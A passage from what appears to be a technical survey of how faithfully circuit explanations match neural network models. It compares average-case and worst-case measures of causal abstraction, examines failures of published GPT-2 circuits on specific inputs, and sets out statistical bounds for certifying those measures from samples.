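This definition also uses the worst intervention, and it requires a cut-off, β. If β is 0.5, an error of 0.49 is ignored, and errors of 0.5 and 50 count equally.

Their last version averages over some interventions as well. An intervention in the simple model can usually happen in many ways in the detailed one. Setting a room to 70°F could in principle mean superheating one corner and freezing the rest, so that the average comes out right, but nobody who sets a thermostat has this in mind. A heater with a fan will most likely spread the heat evenly. Beckers and colleagues argue that the whole point of an abstraction is often to exclude such rare boundary cases, as when people take the ideal gas law to cover only gases in equilibrium. They therefore introduce an intervention distribution, P(i | j), which is the probability that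 the detailed intervention i is what carries out the simple intervention j. The distance becomes

max over j of Σ_u P(u) Σ_i P(i | j) · d( τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), j) ).

Resample ablation is a natural example. The simple model of a circuit claim has one intervention, turning the switch on, and each patch input gives a different way to carry it out in the network. If the discrepancy is a metric, a researcher who draws patch inputs at random and averages the discrepancy over prompts and patch inputs is computing this distance.

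Their argument about boundary cases supports averaging over ways of carrying out an intervention. They don't offer it as a reason to average over contexts, and it is weaker for that purpose. The superheated corner is irrelevant because the thermostat's user never meant to include it, but the claim about the circuit is supposed to cover rare prompts generated by the IOI templates.

An example with two contexts and two interventions shows how far these distances can diverge. The entries are errors.

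| | Common context (probability 0.99) | Rare context (probability 0.01) | Average over contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention A | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Intervention B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The full maximum is 1, from A in the rare context. The mixed measure is 0.1, from B, because A's one large error averages to only 0.01. The largest probability of an error of at least 0.5 is 0.01, from A. If A and B are equally likely, the average over everything is (0.01 + 0.1) / 2, or 0.055. Beckers and colleagues would get 0.055 only if A and B were two ways of carrying out the same intervention in the simple model. If they were different interventions there, the maximum over j would be 0.1, from B.

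The choice of measure also affects which corrections count as improvements. Correcting the explanation to remove A's error reduces the full maximum from 1 to 0.1 but leaves the mixed measure at 0.1. Removing B's errors instead reduces the mixed measure to 0.01 and leaves the full maximum at 1.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Geiger and colleagues define approximate abstraction (which they call approximate transformation) more loosely. The researcher chooses three things:

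- a function Sim that compares the simplified state of the detailed model with the state of the simple one;
- a probability distribution P over interventions;
- a statistic, such as the expected value, that turns the resulting spread of comparisons into one number.

Setting the input is an intervention in their framework, so P covers both inputs and internal changes. They suggest that safety may require a perfectly faithful interpretation on some inputs while others matter less, and they leave the choice to the user.

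In one example from Geiger and colleagues, a detailed model adds two whole numbers and a simple model adds only multiples of ten. Suppose simplifying a number means rounding it down to the nearest ten. For 14 + 22, the detailed model gives 36, which rounds down to 30, and the simple model also gives 10 + 20 = 30. For 17 + 25, the detailed model gives 42, which rounds down to 40, but the simple model still gives 30. The error is 10 when the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and zero otherwise. If all pairs are equally likely, the expected error is 4.5, the figure they give. Using the maximum error instead would give 10.

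The most common measure of this kind in interpretability is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). An interchange intervention runs the network on one input, the base, while setting some internal values to those they take on another input, the source. The researcher makes the corresponding change in the simple model and checks whether the two outputs agree. IIA is the share of interchange interventions on which they do:

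IIA = E over i drawn from P of [ 1 if the outputs agree under i, otherwise 0 ].

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which the input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then whether the two results are the same. In the base input (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". In the source input (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), the first pair doesn't match. If the algorithm runs on the base but takes its result for the first pair from the source, neither pair counts as matching, and the answer changes to "true". The experimenter runs the network on the base, replaces the activity of the neurons thought to hold the first result with their activity on the source, and checks whether the network's answer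 also changes to "true".

With three shapes there are only 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 ways to combine a base with one source and 531,441 ways to combine it with two. Geiger and colleagues checked that the algorithm matches a small network, whose weights they set by hand, under all of these interventions, so the abstraction is exact. On larger domains, researchers test a sample, so the IIA they report is an estimate with a margin of error.

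An IIA below 100 per cent gives little information about where the failures are. Suppose a researcher combines 100 bases with 100 sources, and the outputs disagree in 100 of the 10,000 cases, so IIA is 99 per cent. If all the failures involve the same base, every intervention works on 99 of the 100 inputs, and the mixed measure of Beckers and colleagues is 0.01, counting each failure as an error of 1. If they all involve the same source, one intervention fails on every input, and the mixed measure is 1. Computing IIA separately for each base and each source would distinguish the two cases.

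IIA can be respectable even when the experimenter replaces the wrong neurons. Suppose the network always solves the shapes task, but the replaced neurons have no effect on its output. The network's answer then never changes, and neither does the algorithm's when base and source agree on whether the first pair matches. A random pair of shapes matches with probability 1/3, so base and source agree with probability (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 5/9, and IIA is 56 per cent even though the explanation is wrong about where the result is stored. If nine sources in ten agreed with their base on the first pair, IIA would be 90 per cent. The maximum doesn't depend on these proportions, because one source that disagrees with its base is enough to show the mistake.

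### Expectation or supremum in later work

Later papers differ on how to combine errors across interventions. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) takes the supremum (in effect, the maximum) because it gives a robust, worst-case evaluation, and mentions the mean and the weighted average as alternatives. *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-Based Simulators* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) takes the expectation. Its surrogates are meant to need less computation than simulators that model, say, an epidemic person by person. The interventions are policies such as lockdowns, and policymakers care about some policies more than others, for instance because of what they cost. An expectation can give more weight to the policies they care about more, whereas a policy that nobody would adopt could determine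 the maximum.

That reasoning is sound when the user of the model chooses the interventions and knows roughly how likely each one is. It applies less easily to interchange interventions, in which researchers swap activity inside a network to test whether an explanation is right. For that purpose, an unusual source input for which the explanation fails is at least as informative as a typical one for which it holds.

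Both groups also compare probability distributions of outcomes, not outcomes in each context. Zennaro and colleagues note that two models can agree in this sense while the outcome for a particular individual still differs between them. For example, an algorithm that outputs "John" whenever the network outputs "Mary", and vice versa, has the right distribution of answers if each name is correct half of the time. Errors cancel in the same way when a faithfulness score compares two averages. Taking the maximum over interventions afterwards can't recover an error that was lost in comparing the distributions.

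Even a worst-case error of zero can be uninformative. Zennaro and colleagues compare two simplifications of a causal model of lung cancer. One keeps an effect of smoking on health and has an error of about 0.385. The other has an error of zero because it has only one variable and so contains no causal claims that could be wrong. Circuits have a similar trivial case. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, require a circuit to reproduce the model's output on the whole task set, but note that every model meets this condition if one treats the entire model as a single component.

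Their definition of an interpretation is more lenient. It lets the interpretation differ from the circuit by at most η "across inputs", which most naturally means a limit on each input. In their experiments, however, they take IOI circuits from earlier studies and change components outside them, assuming this leaves the interpretation intact. That assumption can fail on particular prompts if the circuit matches its model only on average.

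### A bounded set of input distributions

Any average over inputs depends on one distribution, and a network may later receive inputs from another. Earlier definitions required a match either under a single fixed distribution or under every possible one. A match under every distribution amounts to a match on every input, since for each input some distribution puts all its probability on it. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) instead requires a match under all distributions in a bounded set.

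The set contains every distribution within a chosen radius of the distribution of the available data. The radius is a 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the root-mean-square distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. With a radius of 1, an adversary could shift every input by 1 unit, or 1 per cent of inputs by 10 units, since 0.01 × 10² = 1. A single bad input 10 units from the data can therefore get a weight of at most about 1 per cent. The requirement approaches a match under the data distribution alone as the radius shrinks to zero, and a match under all distributions as it grows without limit.

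Felekis and colleagues look for the simplification T that minimises

sup over distributions ρ in the ball of E over interventions i of [ error under ρ and i ].

They thus take the worst case over input distributions and the average over interventions, and they say they chose the average for computational convenience. Beckers and colleagues' mixed measure instead averages over inputs and takes the maximum over interventions.

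Their main theoretical results concern the size of the ball and the error inside it. With enough data, a ball of a certain radius contains the true distribution with high probability. That radius shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of samples and d (if greater than 2) is the number of variables in the detailed model. Halving it takes 2^d times as much data, which is 64 times for six variables and about 10³⁰ times for a hundred, so the guarantee would be of little practical use for the activity of a language model. The other result is a limit on the worst-case error:

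worst-case error ≤ E over i of [ ( r_H + ‖Z_i‖ + r_L · ‖T‖ )² ].

Here ‖Z_i‖ is the mismatch on the original data under intervention i, r_L and r_H are the largest shifts an adversary may make to the data of the detailed and the simple model, respectively, and ‖T‖ is the largest factor by which T can stretch a vector. Suppose there is one intervention, with a mismatch of 2, and that r_L = r_H = 1 and ‖T‖ = 3. The squared error is 4 on the original data and can't exceed (1 + 2 + 3)² = 36 after any permitted shift.

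In experiments, they trained simplifications against such an adversary and tested them on noisy data. When the task was to reduce images of coloured digits to 64 features and all test samples were noisy, the average error was 215 with the radius that the theory prescribes and 48 with the best radius they tried. The best competing method had an error of 471, and training without an adversary gave an error of over 22,000. On data from battery manufacturing, the errors were 297 with the prescribed radius, 268 with the best one and 320 without an adversary, a small gain compared with the spread of the results. On clean data from linear models, training without an adversary did slightly better, because the adversary prepares the simplification for shifts that don't occur there.

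These figures are averages over random noise, so they show that training for the worst case improves the average under large shifts, but they don't measure the worst case. The method works only for linear simplifications and assumes the researcher already knows the causal graphs and how interventions correspond. Felekis and colleagues did not test any circuits.

Their idea still applies to a circuit claim, and the table with interventions A and B shows what it adds. If both interventions are equally likely, the average error is 0.05 in the common context and 0.55 in the rare one. When the rare context has probability p, the expected error is 0.05 + 0.5p, which gives the earlier 0.055 for p = 0.01. If a researcher knows only that p is at most 0.05, the expected error could be as high as 0.075. If p could be anything, it could be as high as 0.55, which is the average error over interventions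 on the worst input. The mixed measure, which averages the worst intervention's error over inputs, was 0.1, and the maximum over both inputs and interventions was 1. Since 0.075, 0.55, 0.1 and 1 are all worst cases of different kinds, anyone who reports a worst-case result for a circuit has to state separately how they treated the inputs and the interventions.

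## How far do published circuits depart from their models on the worst inputs?

The most direct measurement so far comes from uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, who looked for the maximum over both prompts and patch inputs. They tested the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small and two other published circuits:

- The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, completes sentences like "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16". Any two digits above 94 are right.
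- The docstring circuit is in a four-layer transformer that has attention heads but no MLPs. Each prompt is a Python function with a description of some of its parameters, and the task is to name the next parameter to describe.

For each circuit, they drew 1,000 prompts and 1,000 patch inputs and computed the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's for all one million possible pairs. In the original datasets, a prompt and its patch input are much more alike, sharing the place and object in the IOI task and the event and century in the greater-than task. They therefore repeated the measurement in an appendix on a million pairs matched in the original way.

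| KL divergence | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free mixing: mean | 5.15 | 2.09 | 3.91 |
| Free mixing: 99th percentile | 9.25 | 4.23 | 8.03 |
| Free mixing: maximum | 14.64 | 5.31 | 12.07 |
| Free mixing: maximum / mean | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Original pairing: mean | 0.59 | 0.08 | 1.38 |
| Original pairing: 99th percentile | 2.49 | 0.33 | 4.57 |
| Original pairing: maximum | 8.83 | 0.60 | 9.97 |
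| Original pairing: maximum / mean | 15 | 7.5 | 7.2 |

When the full model is almost certain of a name, a divergence of D means that the circuit gives that name a probability of about e^(−D). For the IOI circuit under the original pairing, this probability is 55 per cent at the mean divergence, 8 per cent at the 99th percentile and about 1 in 6,800 at the maximum. Under free mixing, it is only 0.6 per cent at the mean divergence.

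Under free mixing, a circuit with a mean of 5.15 fails the average-case test at any reasonable tolerance, so these results don't show a circuit that does well on average but badly on its worst inputs. The original pairing gives a better example, because there the IOI circuit is mediocre on average and completely wrong on a few pairs. The greater-than circuit does well by both standards under the original pairing, and its worst pair has about the same divergence as the IOI circuit's average pair.

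From the free-mixing results, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the worst case is far from the mean for each circuit and that the greater-than circuit is the most robust. The greater-than circuit does have the lowest maximum, but mostly because its divergences are lower throughout, since the maximum is between 2.5 and 3.1 times the mean for all three circuits. Under free mixing, the IOI maximum is 5.6 standard deviations above the mean. This is not extraordinary, because the largest of a million independent draws from a normal distribution would typically be almost 5 above. Under the original pairing, the IOI maximum is 15.5 standard deviations above the mean, so there is much more reason to examine the tail there, although the divergences are smaller.

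All of these maxima come from samples, so the true maximum over everything the templates can generate may be higher. The free-mixing sample uses each prompt in 1,000 of its million pairs, so it is less varied than a million separately drawn pairs, and one odd sentence can account for many of the worst pairs. The IOI prompts mention only eight objects (ring, kiss, bone, basketball, computer, necklace, drink and snack), and the circuit may do worse on others. The same paper proves how many independent samples are needed to bound a percentile, but there is no such result for the maximum.

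### The inputs that fail

In the worst IOI pair under free mixing, Tiffany and Sean go to the house and Sean gives a basketball to someone. In the patch input, Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel gives a drink to someone. The full model's first choice is "Tiffany", but the circuit's is "them", as it is in eight of the ten worst pairs. "Them" would make sense at the end of the patch input, where Daniel could be giving the drink to Samuel and Adam, so the patched activity seems to have overridden the prompt.

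Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed a romantic theme among the worst inputs. Four of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss and two a necklace. The list alone is weak evidence, because all four kisses come from a single sentence about Erica and Justin, and another four pairs involve a basketball. They therefore grouped all the pairs by object and by place, and compared the highest percentiles. The circuit did especially badly on kisses and necklaces, but also on some other objects and some combinations of object and place. This supports a link between romantic objects and large errors. To explain the link, they conjecture that parts of the model outside the circuit may lie dormant in most contexts and become active when something romantic is involved, but they did not identify any such parts.

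The names follow an even more regular pattern. In all ten pairs, someone with a man's name gives something to someone with a woman's name, and the patch input contains only men's names. The circuit's lack of some information about gender could therefore explain these failures about as well as romance could.

The worst pairs under the original pairing help to separate the two ideas, because the pattern in the names disappears but the romantic objects remain. Four of the ten pairs involve a kiss, three a necklace and one a ring. In every pair, the circuit's top prediction is the giver, as if Jacob had given a necklace to Jacob. The patch input mentions the same object as the prompt, so the ablation does not remove the information that the gift is a kiss. If a missing component is responsible, it would have to use the names as well as detect romance, since the names are what the patch input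 changes.

All ten of these prompts contain the phrase "had a lot of fun at the", while all ten of the worst prompts under free mixing contain "went to the". Either the wording matters a great deal or the two experiments used different templates. If the templates differed, the pairing may not explain the whole gap between the means of 0.59 and 5.15.

Seven of the docstring circuit's ten worst pairs under free mixing share one patch input, a function called "image" whose parameters include "file", "filename" and "files". In all seven, the circuit's first choice is "file", which does not occur in the prompt. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso infer that components outside the circuit play a strong role on certain inputs. They also looked for a general pattern in the bad docstring inputs but could not confirm one statistically. Under the original pairing, the circuit's errors are usually parameters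 that occur in the prompt but are not the next one to describe.

The greater-than circuit's worst pairs under free mixing have a very late year in the prompt, most often 1694, and a patch year ending in 01. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso point out that only five completions are possible after 94, compared with 98 after 01. If a model spreads its probability evenly over the possible completions, its outputs for the prompt and patch input differ most when the prompt's year is late. They grouped the pairs by year and confirmed that the circuit does worst on late years and best on early ones. Their explanation accounts for this order but not for the size of the errors. A circuit that ignored the prompt and spread its probability evenly over all 98 completions would have a divergence of log(98/5), or about 3, whereas the worst pair has 5.31.

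Under the original pairing, the prompts in the worst pairs have years ending in 20 or 80, so extreme years do not explain why these pairs are the worst. After 1520, the full model's most probable completions are 30, 25 and 40, and the circuit's are 21, 23 and 22. The full model apparently assigns extra probability to round numbers, and the circuit does so less strongly. All of these completions are later years, so the circuit still performs the task it is named after.

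### Figures that do not fit together

Some of the free-mixing results are inconsistent. One of the ten worst IOI pairs, in which Kevin gives a necklace to Allison, has a listed divergence of 13.50, but the same list gives "Allison" as the circuit's first choice, with a logit 1.47 above the runner-up. These two figures can hardly both be right, because even a circuit that gave all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most log 50,257, or 10.8, and this one picks the right name. Another pair in the IOI list and one in the docstring list have the same problem.

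The greater-than list has the same problem. For a prompt with the year 1788, the full model gives its top two completions logits of 28.32 and 27.60, and the circuit gives the same two completions 28.30 and 27.61. Yet the listed divergence is 5.13, which would normally mean that the two outputs have very little in common. The rise in the greater-than mean from 0.08 to 2.09 under free mixing is also surprising, because the patch year ends in 01 under both pairings and only the event and the century differ.

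uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso obtained the listed outputs by running the worst pairs again, so the error could lie in either calculation. If it lies in the divergences, it could affect the means and percentiles as well. The original-pairing results are safer to rely on, because there the listed outputs are consistent with their divergences. They have a smaller blemish: the lists of worst pairs stop at 7.07 for IOI and 8.73 for docstring, below the maxima of 8.83 and 9.97 in the summary statistics, so the lists and the statistics may come from different samples.

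### A missing component or an unnatural patch?

A circuit can diverge widely from the full model on a prompt because it lacks a component that the model uses there, which is a fault in the explanation. The divergence can also arise because the patch input puts the remaining components in a situation that never occurs in the intact model, in which case the fault may lie only in the test.

The grid of prompts and patch inputs can help show whether a failure comes from the prompt or the patch input. If a prompt fails with nearly all of the 1,000 patch inputs, it probably needs something that the circuit lacks. If nearly all prompts fail with the same patch input, the patch input is the more likely cause. The "image" function looks like the second case, since it appears in seven of the ten worst docstring pairs, each time with a different prompt. The IOI list is mixed, with the sentence about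 Erica and Justin appearing four times and the patch input in which Daniel gives a drink appearing five times. Averages over each row and column of the grid would be better evidence than a list of ten pairs.

Matching the patch input to the prompt removes only some unnatural combinations. In three of the ten worst IOI pairs under the original pairing, the giver's name happens to come first in the patch input, where the prompt has the recipient's name. The ablated connections may then carry the wrong answer into the circuit.

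In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term context distortion for the change in what a circuit's components receive when signals outside the circuit are replaced. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size and found that the average KL divergence sometimes favours the circuit that gives the full model's answer less often. In 100 cases where this wrong preference persisted, they restored some signals to their values in the intact model, and the preference reversed in 96. Because they selected these cases, the result does not estimate how often context distortion causes the wrong preference in general, but it does show that the altered signals can determine which circuit looks better.

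A similar experiment could diagnose a single bad pair. To find the connection responsible, the experimenter would restore the connections outside the circuit one at a time, each to its activity on the prompt itself, until the failure disappeared. To find out why that connection mattered, the experimenter would then give it its activity on several other patch inputs. If most of those values also repaired the output, the first patch input was unusual. If only the prompt's own value worked, the connection carries information that the task needs and the circuit lacks.

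### What later studies measured

In 2024, Miller and colleagues urged researchers to evaluate circuits in both the average case and the worst case. They had found that scores differed widely between individual prompts, and that the IOI circuit scored systematically higher when the giver's name came first in the opening clause than when it came second. Few researchers have followed the advice, and most still report averages.

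Geng and colleagues retested the same three circuits, along with one that completes acronyms, and averaged the KL divergence over prompts. They also measured how often each circuit gives the full model's answer. The published IOI circuit did so 99 per cent of the time on 100 new prompts with three patch inputs each, or all but three of 300 runs. This is hard to reconcile with a mean divergence of 5.15, which would normally mean that the circuit gives almost no probability to the model's most likely name. The two studies may have chosen patch inputs and candidate answers differently, but the contrast is another reason to be wary of the free-mixing figures. The three disagreements are, however, compatible with the rare, severe failures under the original pairing.

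Automated methods can now find many more circuits, and researchers mostly score these by averages too. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a sequence of tokens by copying what followed an earlier occurrence. They warn that aggregate scores can mask failures on single inputs, and they report accuracy separately for common and rare tokens. This is a step towards finding bad inputs, but each score is still an average within its group. They also show that a lenient test can hide a circuit's failures. Accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when they kept every outgoing connection of a component, rather than only those the method had selected.

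In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) scored circuits in models of up to 8 billion parameters by their averages on test sets. They searched for a single circuit on an equal mixture of two unrelated tasks, arithmetic and remembering which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B, this circuit had a normalised score of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes. The circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, so the joint circuit had evidently combined two mechanisms. A good average therefore doesn't show that one mechanism handles all the inputs. Rai, Geva and Yao also found that circuits often fail on other variants of the task they were found on.

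Results for single inputs exist, but mostly as normalised scores. In one experiment, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* searched for a separate circuit for each prompt in a task of choosing between singular and plural verbs. It measured unfaithfulness as the distance of the normalised score from 1. Most prompts had low values, but one reached 20, and its unfaithfulness was about 80 at another circuit size.

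The paper argues that such extremes are largely benign because they tend to occur where changing from the patch input to the prompt barely affects the full model's output, which makes the score's denominator close to zero. Consistent with this, the raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on the prompts where the full model's output changed least.

This is a good reason not to look for the worst inputs with a normalised score, but it doesn't show that the worst inputs are harmless. If raw gaps grow with the model's reaction, the largest ones occur on prompts where the model reacts strongly, and dividing by that reaction makes them look small. The argument also doesn't apply to the results of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, since the KL divergence involves no such division. That measure has a different weakness, which *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* also describes.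 For Pythia-160M, rounding turned some tiny probabilities into exact zeros, and the divergence became infinite. A single such token would ruin the mean as well as the maximum, so experimenters should compute log probabilities directly from the logits.

*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) searches for circuits that explain a model's answer to one particular question, and it also found the normalised score unstable. For three multiple-choice questions on marketing, circuits in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 2.15, 1.32 and −1.57. The paper proposes a replacement that divides the gap between circuit and model by the model's own reaction, caps the result at 1 and subtracts it from 1. The new score lies between 0 and 1, which makes averages more stable, but every circuit whose gap exceeds the model's reaction scores 0, however large the gap.

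Wu and Barez's new score is 0 for the circuits on two of their three questions, although one circuit is much closer to the full model than the other. They measure performance as the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the incorrect ones. On one question, the full model has −0.04 and the circuit 0.10. On the other, the full model has 0.96 and the circuit −0.13, so the model is almost certain of the right answer, while the circuit gives it less probability than the average wrong one. Wu and Barez also average the score over whole datasets. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, they report about 0.6 for circuits with 1.3 per cent of the model's connections. That average could mean that every circuit is moderately good, or that 60 per cent are perfect and the rest are useless.

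Attribution graphs should suit worst-case reporting because each graph explains a single output, but the usual scores don't measure how far a graph departs from the model. The nodes in a graph are features, and the connections estimate how strongly one feature influences another. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) uses 300 conversations to measure what share of the influence in a graph passes through features rather than error terms, which stand for whatever the features miss. It compares groups of 100 conversations, with one length per group, and longer conversations score higher.

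*DifFRACT* (2026), which studies an image generator, checks single graphs more closely. For 86 graphs, it ablates one feature at a time in the original model and measures the effect on the other features. It reports correlations for individual graphs, which show that some are more trustworthy than others. However, a correlation can still be high when a graph gets one important influence badly wrong or underestimates all of them by the same factor.

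## What can sampling show about rare and worst-case failures?

A random sample of inputs can show that a circuit rarely departs far from the full model, but it can't show how far the circuit departs at worst. Suppose a domain contains a billion equally likely inputs and the circuit fails on one of them. A million random draws have about a 0.1 per cent chance of including that input, and if they miss it, the results will look the same as those of a circuit that never fails.

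A sample can put an upper limit on a percentile of the discrepancy, or on the share of inputs whose discrepancy exceeds a tolerance. It can do the same for the mean only if the discrepancy has a known upper limit, and the KL divergence has none. If the divergence were 10,000 on one prompt in 10,000, such prompts would add 1 to the mean, and a sample of 1,000 prompts would miss them about nine times out of ten. These limits hold only with a stated confidence, and only if the researcher draws inputs independently from the distribution the claim is about.

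### Bounding a percentile

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove how many samples it takes to bound a percentile of the discrepancy. Let x_p be the true p-th percentile, so that a share p of inputs have a lower discrepancy. The researcher draws n inputs, sorts their discrepancies from smallest to largest and reports the one at position

k = ⌈(p + s) · n⌉,

where s is a small safety margin and the brackets mean rounding up. The reported value is too low only if at least k of the n draws fell below x_p. Each draw does so with probability p, so the number that do has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Therefore

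P(reported value ≥ x_p) = P(Binomial(n, p) ≤ k − 1).

For example, a researcher estimating the 99th percentile with a margin of 0.005 draws 1,049 samples and reports the 1,044th smallest value, which leaves five larger ones. This value is too low only if five or fewer of the samples came from the worst 1 per cent of inputs. About 10.5 such samples are expected, and the probability of getting five or fewer is about 5 per cent, so the confidence is 95 per cent.

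| Percentile | Confidence | Margin | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 95% | 0.04 | 59 |
| 95th | 95% | 0.01 | 1,282 |
| 95th | 99% | 0.01 | 2,437 |
| 99th | 95% | 0.005 | 1,049 |
| 99th | 99% | 0.005 | 1,736 |
| 99.9th | 99.9% | 0.0005 | 31,236 |

The theorem assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. A wider margin reduces the number of samples needed but makes the bound looser. In the top row, the reported value is the largest of the 59 samples, which typically lies near the 99th percentile, well above the 95th. The exact binomial formula also requires fewer samples than a simpler one based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average strays from the true mean. The simpler formula would require 13.8 million samples in the bottom row.

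For the original pairing of prompts and patch inputs, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso drew a million pairs independently, so the theorem applies. The IOI circuit's 99.9th percentile divergence in that sample was 3.85, and its 99.99th was 5.34. With a margin of 0.0005, the true 99.9th percentile is almost certainly below 5.34. But the theorem doesn't limit the divergence of the remaining 0.1 per cent of pairs, and one pair in the sample reached 8.83. The paper also applies the 0.0005 margin to the 99.99th percentile, which can't be right because 0.9999 + 0.0005 is more than 1, though a margin of 0.00005 would work.

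The free-mixing samples aren't independent, because they come from crossing 1,000 prompts with 1,000 patch inputs. If one prompt in 1,000 failed with every patch input, a million independent pairs would contain about 1,000 failures. A crossed sample contains only 1,000 prompts, so there is a 37 per cent chance (0.999^1000) that it would include none of the failing ones and show no failures in a million pairs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore suggest counting the grid as 1,000 independent samples, which they regard as cautious. This gives 93.4 per cent confidence for the 99th percentile, with a margin of 0.005, compared with practically 100 per cent for a million independent pairs.

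### No failures in n samples

A researcher who has already chosen a tolerance can simply count the inputs that exceed it. Let q be the tail probability, here the true share of inputs on which the discrepancy is above the tolerance. A sample of n independent inputs contains no failure with probability (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. If the failure rate were any higher than this, a clean sample would have had a probability of less than 5 per cent. So after n clean samples, the researcher can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is at most 3/n. For 99 per cent confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. The row with 59 samples in the table is the same calculation, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05.

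A thousand clean samples are consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3 per cent. A million are consistent with a rate as high as three in a million, or 3,000 expected failures in a billion uses. Lowering that limit to one expected failure would take three billion clean samples.

A sample with a few failures can still put a useful upper limit on the failure rate, though the limit is higher than if there had been none. When Geng and colleagues retested the IOI circuit, it gave a different answer from the full model in three of 300 runs. If those runs had been independent, the true rate would be at most about 2.6 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But they used only 100 different prompts, so the runs weren't all independent and the real limit is higher.

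The limit also depends on where the inputs come from. If some inputs are up to 100 times as common in use as in the sample, the failure rate can be up to 100 times as high, which raises the 3,000 possible failures to 300,000.

### Certifying an average

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adds this kind of guarantee to the averages that researchers already report. Before testing, the researcher must declare the distribution of inputs, the distribution of interventions, and a score Y between 0 and 1 for each run. The guarantee applies to the mean of Y over both distributions. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is one such mean. Y can also be a KL divergence if the researcher caps it and rescales it to between 0 and 1.

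For a number of runs n fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality states that the sample average lies within

√( ln(2/η) / (2n) )

of the true mean with probability at least 1 − η. To get within 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence takes about 18,400 runs, and to get within 0.02 takes a quarter of that.

This guarantee fails if the researcher checks the result every 100 runs and stops when it looks good, because every check is another chance for a lucky fluctuation. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which give an interval after every run, with at least a 95 per cent probability that all the intervals contain the true mean. A simple way to build one is to allow the n-th interval an error probability of 6η/(π²n²), since these probabilities add up to η. This method needs many more runs, about 139,000 to get within 0.01 of the true mean.

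A tighter construction uses imaginary bets. For every possible value m of the mean, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets before each run on whether the score will be above or below m. After n runs, the gambler's money is

(1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) · (1 + λ₂(Y₂ − m)) · … · (1 + λ_n(Y_n − m)),

where each stake λ depends only on earlier runs. If m is the true mean, the bets are fair, and the probability that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore rule out every m against which the gambler has reached 20. When the scores vary little, this happens quickly. In Asiaee's experiments, betting needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs than the Hoeffding version.

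The method also lets a researcher concentrate on likely failures without changing the claim. Suppose 1 per cent of interventions always fail and the rest never do. The researcher directs 30 per cent of draws to the failing interventions and takes the other 70 per cent from the declared distribution. Failing interventions now make up 30.7 per cent of runs, so a plain average would greatly exaggerate the failure rate. To correct this, the researcher weights each score by the intervention's probability under the declared distribution divided by its probability under the sampling actually used. The weight for failing interventions is 1/30.7, which brings the weighted average back to 1 per cent. Because 70 per cent of draws still follow the declared distribution, no weight can exceed 1/0.7, or 1.43.

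Asiaee tried the method on a small network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The simplified models kept between 64 and 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test was an interchange intervention that gave some of the kept units their values from another image, and the score recorded whether the network and the simplified model still agreed. The best simplified model kept the 256 units whose activity varied most:

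| Probability of swapping each unit | Estimated IIA | Runs to certify at least 0.90 (betting) | Runs to certify at least 0.90 (Hoeffding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 64 | 1,141 |
| 0.5 | 0.689 | Not certified | Not certified |

The simplified model is the same in both rows, so the whole drop from 0.990 to 0.689 comes from the choice of intervention distribution. The choice of score also matters more when the swap probability is high. In a separate analysis, three scores all lay between 0.94 and 0.99 when the swap probability was 0.2 or less. At 0.5, agreement of answers gave 0.674 and a capped KL divergence gave 0.578, and their confidence intervals didn't overlap.

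A copy of the network with no units removed also took 64 runs to certify. Under the zero-failure rule, 29 clean runs would have been enough to exclude a 10 per cent failure rate if the researcher had fixed that number in advance. Much of the difference comes from allowing the researcher to stop at any time.

For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Asiaee ran the model on a corrupted prompt, copied in the activity that certain heads had on the original prompt, and measured how much of the original logit difference this restored. Circuits of 3 to 13 heads restored 95.9 to 97.2 per cent on average. The 13-head circuit passed 0.95 after 357 runs with betting, and the 3-head circuit after 840. Neither passed within the 2,000-run limit with the Hoeffding version.

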